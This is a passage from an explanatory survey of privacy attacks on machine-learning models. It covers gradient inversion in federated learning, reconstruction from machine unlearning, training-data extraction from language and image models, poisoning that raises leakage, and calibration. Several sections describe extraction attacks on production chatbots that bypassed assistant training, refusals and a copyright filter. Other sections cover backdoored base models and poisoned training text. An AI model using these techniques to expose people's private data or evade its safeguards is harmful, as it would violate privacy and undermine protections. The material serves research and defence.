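where g is the client's gradient and ∇ is taken with respect to the weights θ. According to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the public version of this attack targeted small, simple networks. In 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients and added a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This produced better images and worked on ResNets with larger photographs.

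Attackers can often work out an example's label before they try to reconstruct the example itself. For a single example, the gradient for each class's bias in the last layer is the model's confidence in that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. The correct class is therefore the only one with a negative gradient.

Du and colleagues tested four versions of gradient matching on ResNet-18. The attacks worked well on pictures smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but less well on larger pictures or batches. Even good reconstructions could lack important details. In pictures of clocks, the attack recovered the outline but not the time.

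### Recovering text

Text is harder to recover by small adjustments because an attacker can't change a word gradually. But language models leak text in another way. Most are transformers, which represent each token as a list of d numbers called an embedding. In a transformer's attention layers, the gradient of one set of weights consists of weighted sums of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, these sums cover only part of the space of possible embeddings. DAGER, an attack by Ivo Petrov and colleagues (2024), tests every token in the vocabulary and keeps those whose embeddings lie in that part.

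The test becomes less useful as the number of tokens approaches d, because the sums then cover nearly the whole space and almost any token passes. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses a similar test only to rank the tokens. It assembles the highest-ranked tokens into candidate sentences, computes each candidate's gradient, and picks the few candidates whose gradients have a weighted sum closest to the client's gradient. Li and Li tested the method on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in words and word order and gives 100 for a perfect match.

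| Reviews per batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

Both attacks did better on short sentences. With 16 per batch, DAGER scored 85 to 87 and SOMP scored 90 to 93. Neither attack requires an altered model or knowledge of the labels, but in these tests the clients took a single training step.

Encoders, which read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word, are harder to attack because every token affects the representation of every other. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) adjust all the embeddings together until they fit the gradients. They report a word overlap of 60% for batches of up to 16 texts, but their attacker has to know the number of texts and the length of each. LAMP, an earlier attack, needed exact lengths too. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025)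 points out that LAMP also depended on clients switching off dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training.

Many organisations adapt a language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. This makes the updates much smaller, but they can still leak training text. *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering 98% to nearly 100% of tokens from batches of eight texts and 42% to 52% from batches of 64.

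### Larger batches, local steps and combined updates

Most of these attacks assume the server receives the exact gradient of one batch. With FedAvg, the attacker sees only the total change in the weights after several steps, and each step used slightly different weights. Du and colleagues measured the effect on sets of four CIFAR-10 pictures using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. Reconstructions from gradient matching scored 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight, and the researchers considered anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. When clients split their data into small batches, knowing the training settings hardly helped the attacker. The tests covered at most ten steps, and clients with thousands of examples would take far more.

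Li and Li also tested their text attack under FedAvg and report that it still recovered substantial information, so the results for small images may not hold for text.

Valadi and colleagues found that many modern image networks resist gradient matching even when the batch contains a single photograph and the attacker knows the label. Of five networks trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second photograph to the batch reduced the result almost to noise. Small design choices mattered, since a ResNet-18 leaked its training pictures when it normalised its signals before each convolution but not when it normalised them afterwards.

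They tested one target picture per setting and did not give the attacker an image generator, which can make attacks considerably stronger. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution pictures, conditions similar to those in which their attacks succeeded. The peeling attack, by contrast, recovered nearly all of 128 photographs, which suggests that a network's design can matter more than the batch size.

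Clients can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of their updates. If 16 clients each contribute the gradient of 64 photographs, the server receives the equivalent of the gradient of one batch of 1,024. At that batch size, peeling recovered only 0.7% of ImageNet pictures from an unaltered model.

Even when reconstruction fails, an update may reveal a general property of a client's data. Domingo-Ferrer considers this a minor risk for most models because such properties rarely concern an individual, but he makes an exception for clients whose data describe one person or a few. For example, if the client is a phone and the data are its owner's health measurements, a general property of the data describes the owner.

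### Servers that alter the model

These objections are weaker when the server is malicious, because it can send out a model designed to leak. Liam Fowl and colleagues inserted a very large layer at the front of the network to keep the examples apart. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues kept the structure but changed the first layer's weights so that each neuron responded to few inputs. With 1,000 neurons, they recovered about half the examples in a batch of 100.

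Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi mainly change the biases. They choose how many examples should activate each neuron, so that every round of subtraction is likely to isolate new examples. Without any outside data, the attack recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet pictures. With one batch of similar data to set the biases, it recovered 99% of 350 CIFAR-10 pictures and all 512 records in a batch of smartphone measurements.

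Dario Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server can get around secure aggregation, which combines clients' updates, by sending different versions of the model to different clients.

Du and colleagues reply that clients can easily detect such tampering, because it adds strange layers or changes weights on a large scale. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on large batches that leaves the network's structure unchanged, which removes the most obvious warning sign. Detection also protects only clients that inspect the model. For the attacker, altering the model overcomes the obstacle of large batches more convincingly than that of many local steps, because the peeling attack still needs the gradient of a single step.

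### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

An attacker can get similar information outside federated learning by comparing two versions of a model. Suppose a person asks a company to delete their record, and the company retrains its model without it (machine unlearning). The attacker then has the two models that the baseline test compares, one trained with the person's data and one without.

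Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, worked this out for linear regression. If β⁺ and β⁻ are the weights before and after the deletion of record x, then

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

The matrix C describes how the attributes vary together in the training data, and the attacker estimates it from public records of similar people. The number α is unknown, but the formula's constant term acts like an extra attribute that equals 1 for everyone. The attacker can therefore cancel α by dividing the left-hand side by its last entry, as with the bias gradient. If the left-hand side is (6, −3, 1.5), dividing by 1.5 gives (4, −2, 1), so the deleted record was (4, −2).

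On census data from three American states, the attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly from models that predicted income. A tracing attack on the same kind of model, the likelihood-ratio attack with 64 shadow models, had done little better than guessing. Asking for deletion could therefore expose someone whom the original model had hardly exposed. More thorough deletion can't prevent this, because the researchers had already retrained each model from scratch without the deleted record.

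This attacker needs much less knowledge than the one Balle and colleagues studied, who had every training record except the target. This attacker uses the second model in place of those records.

For other models, Bertran and colleagues multiply the change in weights by an estimate of the loss's second derivatives. This gives approximately the gradient of the deleted record, from which the attacker can reconstruct the record. Reconstructions from logistic regression were less exact, but many were close to the deleted records. The attack also produced recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures from a classifier with only one trained layer. The researchers did not test deep networks in which every layer was trained, and the approximation may be much worse for these.

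Black-box access can be enough to learn about the data an update deleted or added. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes simple attacks that identify deleted examples, using the same difference in fit as tracing. The Updates-Leak attack, by Ahmed Salem and colleagues, reconstructs added examples. As Wen and colleagues explain, the attacker trains many shadow models to imitate the update and learns to rebuild examples from the change in confidences. The attack's standard configuration uses 10,000 shadow models.

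The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that access to both versions of a model is sometimes unrealistic, especially for attackers who can only query it. It is realistic if a company publishes its weights, because anyone can keep the old copy. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists postponing deletions as a possible defence. A company that waits could delete several records together, which would mix their effects on the weights, as a larger batch mixes the gradients of several photographs.

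## How do generative models repeat their training data?

A generative model normally outputs text or pictures, and some of that output may copy a training example, so the attacker's main task is to recognise the copies. To get a training example out of a classifier or a shared update, an attacker has to solve equations or search for an image that fits.

### Why a model that predicts can also copy

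Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that memorising every continuation would be the optimal solution to the training task, because a language model's loss on a training document is lowest when it gives every token a probability of 1. A model usually can't store all its training text, and it lowers the loss mostly by learning general patterns. But general patterns don't help it predict the digits of a phone number, which it can get right only by memorising them.

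An image diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program mixes a picture x with random noise ε:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The model f receives x′, the noise level and usually a caption, and training minimises ‖ε − f(x′)‖², the error in its estimate of the noise. If a caption nearly always came with the same picture in training, the best noise estimates for that caption lead back to that picture as the model turns random noise into an image.

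Model inversion recovers a typical face for patient 212, whereas an image generator trained on the clinic's photographs could output an actual photograph, including the plaster and the wall clock.

### Planted secrets and exposure

Canaries, the random records that a publisher can plant to prove that a model used its text, also serve to measure memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They then ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them. The planted number came first, and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. Their measure of such results is the secret's exposure, in bits:

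exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A secret that ranks first among a million candidates has an exposure of about 20 bits, and one that ranks thousandth has about 10. A number that nobody planted will typically rank about halfway down, which gives 1 bit. Exposure measures how much the model helps someone guess the secret, not how often the model outputs it. In the example, the model's most likely first digit was 0 although the planted number began with 2, so a user who let the model finish the sentence would not have seen the secret.

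The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store its 5 megabytes of training text. Overfitting was not the cause either, since in a related test, exposure peaked at about the point where the model did best on new text.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the emails of millions of users. When they inserted a phrase 10,000 times into a billion training sequences, its exposure reached only 10 bits, meaning it was about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative but still very unlikely to be suggested. They found no measurable memorization of very rare phrases.

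Newer experiments at OpenAI show how much exposure depends on the design of the test. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights, to classify bank customers' questions. They planted 64 records, each with a customer's name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. When the question did not contain the code, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 repetitions, but when it did, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64. In the second case, the model had learned to copy the code from the question without linking it to the customer, and when the researchers substituted a different code, it always copied the new one. An auditor who leaves the secret in the prompt may therefore report this copying as a leak of training data.

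Exposure also depended on when secrets appeared in training. With eight repetitions and training steps of constant size, median exposure was 3.7 bits for secrets in the first fifth of training and 13.3 for those in the last fifth. When the steps shrank over the course of training, as they often do in practice, the figures were 8.8 and 1.3. In a model that handles both pictures and text, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that adding secrets that appeared more often raised the median exposure of secrets planted once from 4.1 to 7.0 bits. Because exposure varies with these conditions, a low value in one test is weak evidence that real records are safe.

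### Measuring the extraction of real text

For real documents, researchers distinguish two kinds of memorisation. Discoverable memorisation means the model correctly continues a training passage when given its true beginning. The usual test, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), prompts the model with 50 tokens from the passage and checks whether the next 50 match. Extractable memorisation usually means an attacker can get the passage without already having the document. Testing for discoverable memorisation suits a developer who wants to check a model against its own training data, while testing for extractable memorisation is closer to a real attack.

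Chance also plays a part, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the full passage has a probability of only 0.5%, but at 0.99 per token it is about 60%. If a passage has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

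1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. Always choosing the most likely next token reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage and then went wrong, because the correct 37th token was only the second most likely. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so 13 attempts would have about a 90% chance of producing it at least once.

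Testing only a model's likeliest continuation can miss most of the training data that a persistent user could extract. Of 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron in the training data of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, 1.3% were extractable by this test. With unlimited random attempts, the figure was 9.0%. But the test overstates the risk from users who make only a few attempts and want to be almost certain of success.

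### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues carried out the first large extraction of training data from a language model, using GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They generated a large amount of text and picked out passages to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability compared with a reference such as a second model. This comparison corrects for how easy a passage is to predict, a correction that also improves tracing. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some copied text had appeared in only one training document, though possibly several times within it. GPT-2 was barely overfitted, with a loss on its training text only about 10% lower than on new text.

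In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) extracted more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen together, including photographs of individual people. For Stable Diffusion, they took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all. Different random noise should lead to different images, so they suspected a copy when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They did not count a recognisable new picture of Barack Obama, because it was far from every training image. Since they chose captions of duplicated images, the count doesn't show how often ordinary users would get a copy.

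Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted copies of training images with far less computation than earlier attacks, including some from Midjourney v4. Some copies matched a training image except in certain areas, so comparing whole images would miss them.

Later in 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reported an attack on ChatGPT that bypassed the training that makes the model behave like an assistant. The model then output training data at 150 times its normal rate, and the longest copied passage had slightly more than 4,000 characters. The paper also reported finding 165,628 different memorised 50-token sequences in GPT-2, with an estimated total of about 690,000. The earlier attack on GPT-2 had found only about 600 examples because people had checked the candidates by hand, so a low count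 may reflect a limited search.

### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights are public on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. They prompted the model with the first half of each window and counted the second half as extracted if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%.

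Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, could reproduce about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But it could reproduce passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, by one of the writers who sued Meta, the share was below 0.4%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The Llama results show that such averages are a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model has memorised.

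Cooper and colleagues had Llama generate nearly all of the 304-page book *Harry Potter* from its first few words. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. They supplied chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped, but no other text from the book.

Commercial models have safeguards against such copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results.

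| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests | Had to bypass refusals at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers also had to avoid triggering a copyright filter on Gemini. The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised, because the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% mostly reflects its safeguards. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, although Claude reproduced more than 94% of each of three of those books. All four models failed at the first step with a novel from July 2025, which was too recent to be in the training data.

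### Repetition, model size and duplicates

Repetition strongly increases memorisation. When Schwarzschild and colleagues spread planted codes evenly through the training of a small language model, median exposure was about 4 bits after eight appearances and reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by the 16th. Larger models also memorise more. In Hayes and colleagues' tests on Enron emails, a model with 1 billion weights reproduced 0.76% of the emails when always choosing the most likely token, and a model with 12 billion reproduced 3.07%.

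Models of similar size can still differ widely in how much of a text they reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering 49% of the novel *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Differences in training probably explain much of this gap, but the companies have not published enough about their data for anyone to identify which differences matter.

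Several earlier studies found that removing duplicates from the training data makes a model less likely to repeat it. The planted codes suggest that even halving the number of copies can make a secret much harder to guess. But GPT-2 still leaked training data even though OpenAI had removed duplicate documents, because the same string can occur several times on one page or on many different pages. Webster also extracted copies of training images from image generators whose developers had removed duplicates.

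Famous passages are especially hard to remove from training data. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book that quotes the King James Bible and an Obama speech. The model still reproduced passages from the Bible and a line from the speech. Removing duplicates also does not protect text that occurs only once. *The Secret Sharer* reports that, in a translation model, a secret planted once was already about 1,000 times as likely as chance would predict. After four repetitions, the model had memorised it completely.

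### Does the prompt supply the answer?

Models can reproduce more of their training data when given longer prompts. With 50-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and with 800-token prompts, nearly 80%. The weights are the same in both cases, so the model hasn't memorised more. The longer prompt may help it retrieve what it has stored, or may just make the rest easier to guess. Even with the standard 50-token prompts, this would be a poor way to obtain a book, because an attacker who needs a prompt for every 50-token passage must already have half the text.

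The usual control is to run the same test on text the model can't have seen. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama on a novel from 2025, using prompts of up to 800 tokens. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every 50-token continuation had a probability below one in a quadrillion. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with unseen spam, which is only a rough match for business emails. A Pythia model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing a given email within 500,000 attempts for 4.4% of the Enron emails, but for only 0.3% of the spam.

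A model can sometimes reproduce a passage because the text is predictable rather than memorized, and this is much more likely for short passages. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. When the model had to produce the next ten tokens, it was right for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones. Predictability alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent copies. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one apparent false positive turned out to have been in the training data.

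Optimised prompts can mislead in the same way. Other researchers had treated a quotation as memorised if they could find a prompt shorter than the quotation that made the model output it. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, then got the same model to output something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

They also used matched text to set a threshold for whole books. For each of four books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, they took a newer book by the same author and removed passages that quoted older works. They then set the threshold at the probability of the most probable remaining passage. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10⁻²¹, and by this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. A threshold based on a different comparison book might have been higher, since they used only one,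 but 55.6% of the novel would still pass at a threshold 100,000 times as high.

Someone who can only sample from the model could not realistically extract most of that text. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At 1,000 attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% allowing small differences. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker can generate it within a realistic number of attempts. The other memorised passages still matter for tracing, which doesn't require the model to output them.

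## How do data edits made for calibration differ from privacy attacks?

Developers often alter training data for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as calibration, which means making a model's confidence match how often it is right. Such an edit isn't an attack because nobody learns private information by making it, but it can make a later attack much easier or harder.

### What calibration measures

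Suppose the login kiosk makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 90%, and 70 of them are right. Its confidence is then 20 percentage points too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence p,

P(prediction is right, given confidence p) = p

To test this, researchers run the model on new photographs, sort its predictions into groups with similar confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

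ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If the kiosk also makes 300 predictions with a confidence of 60% and 180 of those are right, the second group has no gap. The overall error is 100/400 × 0.20 = 0.05.

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. A small network of an older type had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in those classifications. During part of one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those pictures rose.

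### Label smoothing, mixup and temperature scaling

Label smoothing makes the labels less certain. Normally the label for a photograph gives 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. With a smoothing strength α and C classes, the developer replaces the label y with

(1 − α) y + α/C

With three classes and a strength of 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). For the clinic's 500 patients and the more usual strength of 0.1, the correct patient gets 0.9002 and each of the others gets 0.0002. Training now raises the confidence in the correct patient only up to 0.9002 and lowers it above that.

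Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing can improve calibration considerably. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a smoothing strength of 0.05 cut the calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024. On ImageNet, a strength of 0.1 cut it from 0.071 to 0.035.

Mixup changes the pictures as well as the labels. The training program picks two examples and blends them in the same proportion:

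new picture = λ x₁ + (1 − λ) x₂

new label = λ y₁ + (1 − λ) y₂

If λ is 0.7, the program blends the images of two patients at 70% and 30% and labels the result in the same proportions. It draws λ at random for each pair, and a strength setting determines how even the blends tend to be. At a strength of 0.4, the fainter image makes up 16% of the blend on average, and at 2.5 it makes up 33%. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that this blending improved calibration in tests on image classifiers.

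"Calibration edit" is a convenient name for both methods, although it isn't an established term. Temperature scaling has the same purpose but doesn't change the data. After training, the developer divides the raw scores by a temperature T, the same step that an attacker can use against an overconfident defence. For raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the top confidence from 87% to 67%. Developers choose the temperature using data held out of training, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. In tests by Müller and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.021 on CIFAR-100 and 0.022 on ImageNet, slightly better than label smoothing.

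### Writing to the data and reading from the model

A calibration edit changes the training data before the model is trained, while a privacy attack extracts information from the trained model. The table also includes two mixed cases, in which someone tampers with the data or the inputs.

| | Who acts | When | Access | Purpose | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration edit | The developer | Before or during training | The training data | Confidence that matches accuracy | Accuracy, or calibration itself if the strength is wrong |
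| Tracing | Someone who has a person's record | After training | Queries or weights | To learn if the record was in the data | Secrecy of membership |
| Model inversion | Someone who knows a class or part of a record | After training | Queries or weights | A typical face or a missing attribute | Secrecy of appearance or attributes |
| Reconstruction | Someone who receives weights or updates | During or after training | Usually weights or updates | A particular training example | Secrecy of that example |
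| Extraction | A user of a generative model | After training | Usually queries | Text or images that the model copies | Secrecy, and control over copying |
| Poisoning to raise leakage | Someone who contributes data | Before training, and again afterwards | Some of the training data, then queries | To expose other people's records | Secrecy |
| Distorting confidence | Usually someone who submits inputs | Usually after training | Queries or weights | Misleading confidence | Reliability |

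A developer who smooths labels already has all the photographs and treats every patient the same way, while an attacker usually has a particular target and is missing some information about it. Calibration edits and privacy attacks can still affect each other, because tracing and inversion both rely on the model's confidence, which the edits are meant to change.

Mixup also changes what an attacker can reconstruct. If a clinic trains a model on blended photographs, the model's weights and updates depend on the blends, so even an exact reconstruction would give the attacker blended images. The attacker would still have to separate the original photographs, but a blend that is 95% one patient would hide very little.

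### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to someone else's training data, usually to cause errors. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) instead used it to make a model reveal other people's records in the same data.

The attacker wants the clinic's own copy of the target's photograph to make as much difference to the model as possible. Adding more copies with the correct label would make tracing harder, because the model would then memorise the photograph whether or not the clinic had used it.

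Tramèr and colleagues first show this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new picture by majority vote among the labels of the most similar training pictures, here the top three. The attacker adds two copies of the target's photograph, one with the correct label and one with a wrong label, and a slightly altered version with the same wrong label. If the clinic's copy is in the data, there are three exact matches, and the correct label wins two to one. If it isn't, the altered version takes the third place and the wrong label wins. As long as no other training picture is as similar to the photograph as the altered version, the classifier's label for the photograph reveals with certainty whether the clinic's copy was in the training data.

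A similar trick works on neural networks, although they are less predictable. The attacker adds several copies of the photograph, all with the same wrong label, so that the correctly labelled original becomes an outlier with a large influence on the model. On CIFAR-10, eight such copies, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the share of members identified by the likelihood-ratio attack from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

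For one picture of a ship, a model trained without poisoning had between 99.99% and 100% confidence in "ship" if the picture was in the training data and between 99.98% and 100% if it wasn't, so the two cases were nearly impossible to tell apart. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the training data, confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% if the original was also there and 0% to 2.4% if it wasn't. The poisoning made the model far less confident about the picture, but it also made it far easier to tell whether the original was in the training data.

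Poisoning hardly affected the pictures that were already easiest to trace. For the hardest 5%, four poisoned copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%, so a patient with an unremarkable photograph can't assume it will be hard to trace. With 16 copies, a single confidence threshold for all pictures worked nearly as well as using shadow models, so the attacker can also avoid the heavy computation of training them.

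For poisoning to help tracing, every copy needs the same wrong label. When Tramèr and colleagues gave each of four copies a different wrong label, tracing worked worse at low false-positive rates than with no poisoning. The picture's five labels, including the correct one, then average out to 20% for each of five classes, which amounts to very strong label smoothing. Almost the same change to the data can therefore expose a record or hide it, depending on whether the wrong labels match.

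The targeted attack requires the attacker to have the photograph, or one much like it, before training begins. An attacker who supplies half the training data doesn't need a target. In a test that imitated two organisations pooling their data, one side gave all its pictures the same label. This raised the share of the other side's training examples it could identify from 9% to 16%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Cryptography that hides each side's data from the other during training does not prevent this attack.

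Poisoning also helped with other attacks. Adding 64 poisoned sentences to a language model's training text reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a planted six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. In attribute inference on census records, poisoning raised the true-positive rate by a factor of 30.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to secrets in forms, such as a social security number in an employee's record. The attacker knows the layout of the form but not the number. They add decoy records with the same layout but different numbers, and try to make training raise the model's loss on them. The real number then stands out as the only one with a low loss, so the model has to memorise it. An attacker who can only contribute text can't change the training program to raise the loss, but can make ordinary training do so by putting a few specially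 chosen tokens in front of each decoy. This version exposed up to 86% of the secrets in language models and up to 83% in models that also handle images. To choose the tokens, the attacker needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the target.

Attackers can also set up an attack before a company uses its private data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes recent work in which an attacker hides a backdoor in a base model and later extracts the data that someone else used to fine-tune it. In *TabPATE* (2026), the records are in the prompt rather than the training data, as worked examples for a model that classifies table rows. Adding 20 mislabelled copies of a record raised the average AUC for tracing it from 0.73 to 0.96.

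### Attacks that distort confidence

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies a threat with a confusingly similar name. The attacker makes small changes to an input to change the model's confidence without changing its top prediction. This can make the model underconfident, overconfident or randomly confident.

The most harmful version lowers the confidence of correct predictions as far as possible and raises that of wrong ones to 100%. With K classes, the top prediction's confidence can't be lower than 1/K. If the model's accuracy is q, the calibration error can therefore reach

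q (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

For a kiosk with 500 patients and 94% accuracy, this value is 0.998, and the accuracy does not change. A hospital that refers uncertain diagnoses to a doctor would then refer the correct ones and act on the wrong ones.

These attacks make a model less reliable, but the attacker learns nothing about the training data. Obadinma and colleagues describe a poisoning attack by Zeng and colleagues (2023) that makes a model highly confident about chosen inputs unlike anything it was built to classify. This attack doesn't reveal training data either. At the clinic, it could get a stranger past the kiosk, but it would not reveal any patient's photograph.

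### Label smoothing can help or hinder inversion

Calibration edits can affect privacy even though nobody intends them to. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) were the first to test how label smoothing affects model inversion. They also tested negative smoothing, which uses a strength below zero. With three classes and a strength of −0.3, the label becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). The model's confidence in the correct class can never reach 1.2, so training keeps pushing it up. Negative smoothing tends to make a model overconfident, and they propose it as a defence against model inversion, not as a way to improve calibration.

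They began with a toy problem in which each example is a point on a plane and belongs to one of three classes. An attack took a point from one class and moved it until the model was more than 95% confident that it belonged to another.

| Labels | Steps taken | Distance from the nearest training point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 763 | 3.23 |
| Smoothed, strength 0.05 | 3,113 | 0.65 |
| Smoothed, strength −0.05 | 53 | Far away, near the class boundary |

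The model trained with ordinary labels was confident almost everywhere, so the attack could stop early. Positive smoothing made the model confident only near the training points, so the attack had to get close to them before it could stop. The stopping rule exaggerates this difference somewhat, because the attack stops at 95% confidence, and a smoothing strength of 0.05 with three classes trains the model toward only 96.7%. But positive smoothing still led to the result closest to the training points when Struppek and colleagues ran every attack for 5,000 steps.

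They then ran Plug & Play, the attack that searches with a ready-made face generator, against ResNet-152 networks trained on 1,000 celebrities from CelebA.

| Labels | Accuracy on new photographs | Calibration error | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance to the real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1% | 0.09 | 81.8% | 0.74 |
| Smoothed, strength 0.1 | 95.1% | 0.45 | 92.9% | 0.61 |
| Smoothed, strength −0.05 | 83.6% | 0.22 | 26.4% | 1.04 |

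Positive smoothing made the attack more accurate and the rebuilt faces more like the real ones. Part of the reason may be that the network became more accurate, since more accurate networks tend to leak more. The effect was largest when data were scarce. With ten photographs of each person in FaceScrub, smoothing raised attack accuracy from 43% to 60%, and the network's accuracy on new photographs from 66% to 82%.

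The way the network arranges the photographs internally is also part of the explanation. Müller and colleagues had found that smoothing pulls each class's training examples into a tight cluster and removes information about how individual examples differ. Despite that loss of information, a tight, well-separated cluster is a clearer target for inversion, which aims for a typical face.

Surprisingly, both kinds of smoothing made calibration worse in the table. A network that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by much on average, so an error of 0.45 means positive smoothing left its confidence far too low. The rise in leakage on CelebA therefore can't be a side effect of better calibration. Smoothing did improve calibration in one case, a DenseNet-121 trained on FaceScrub, where the error fell from 0.19 to 0.05, but attack accuracy barely changed, from 96.1% to 94.9%.

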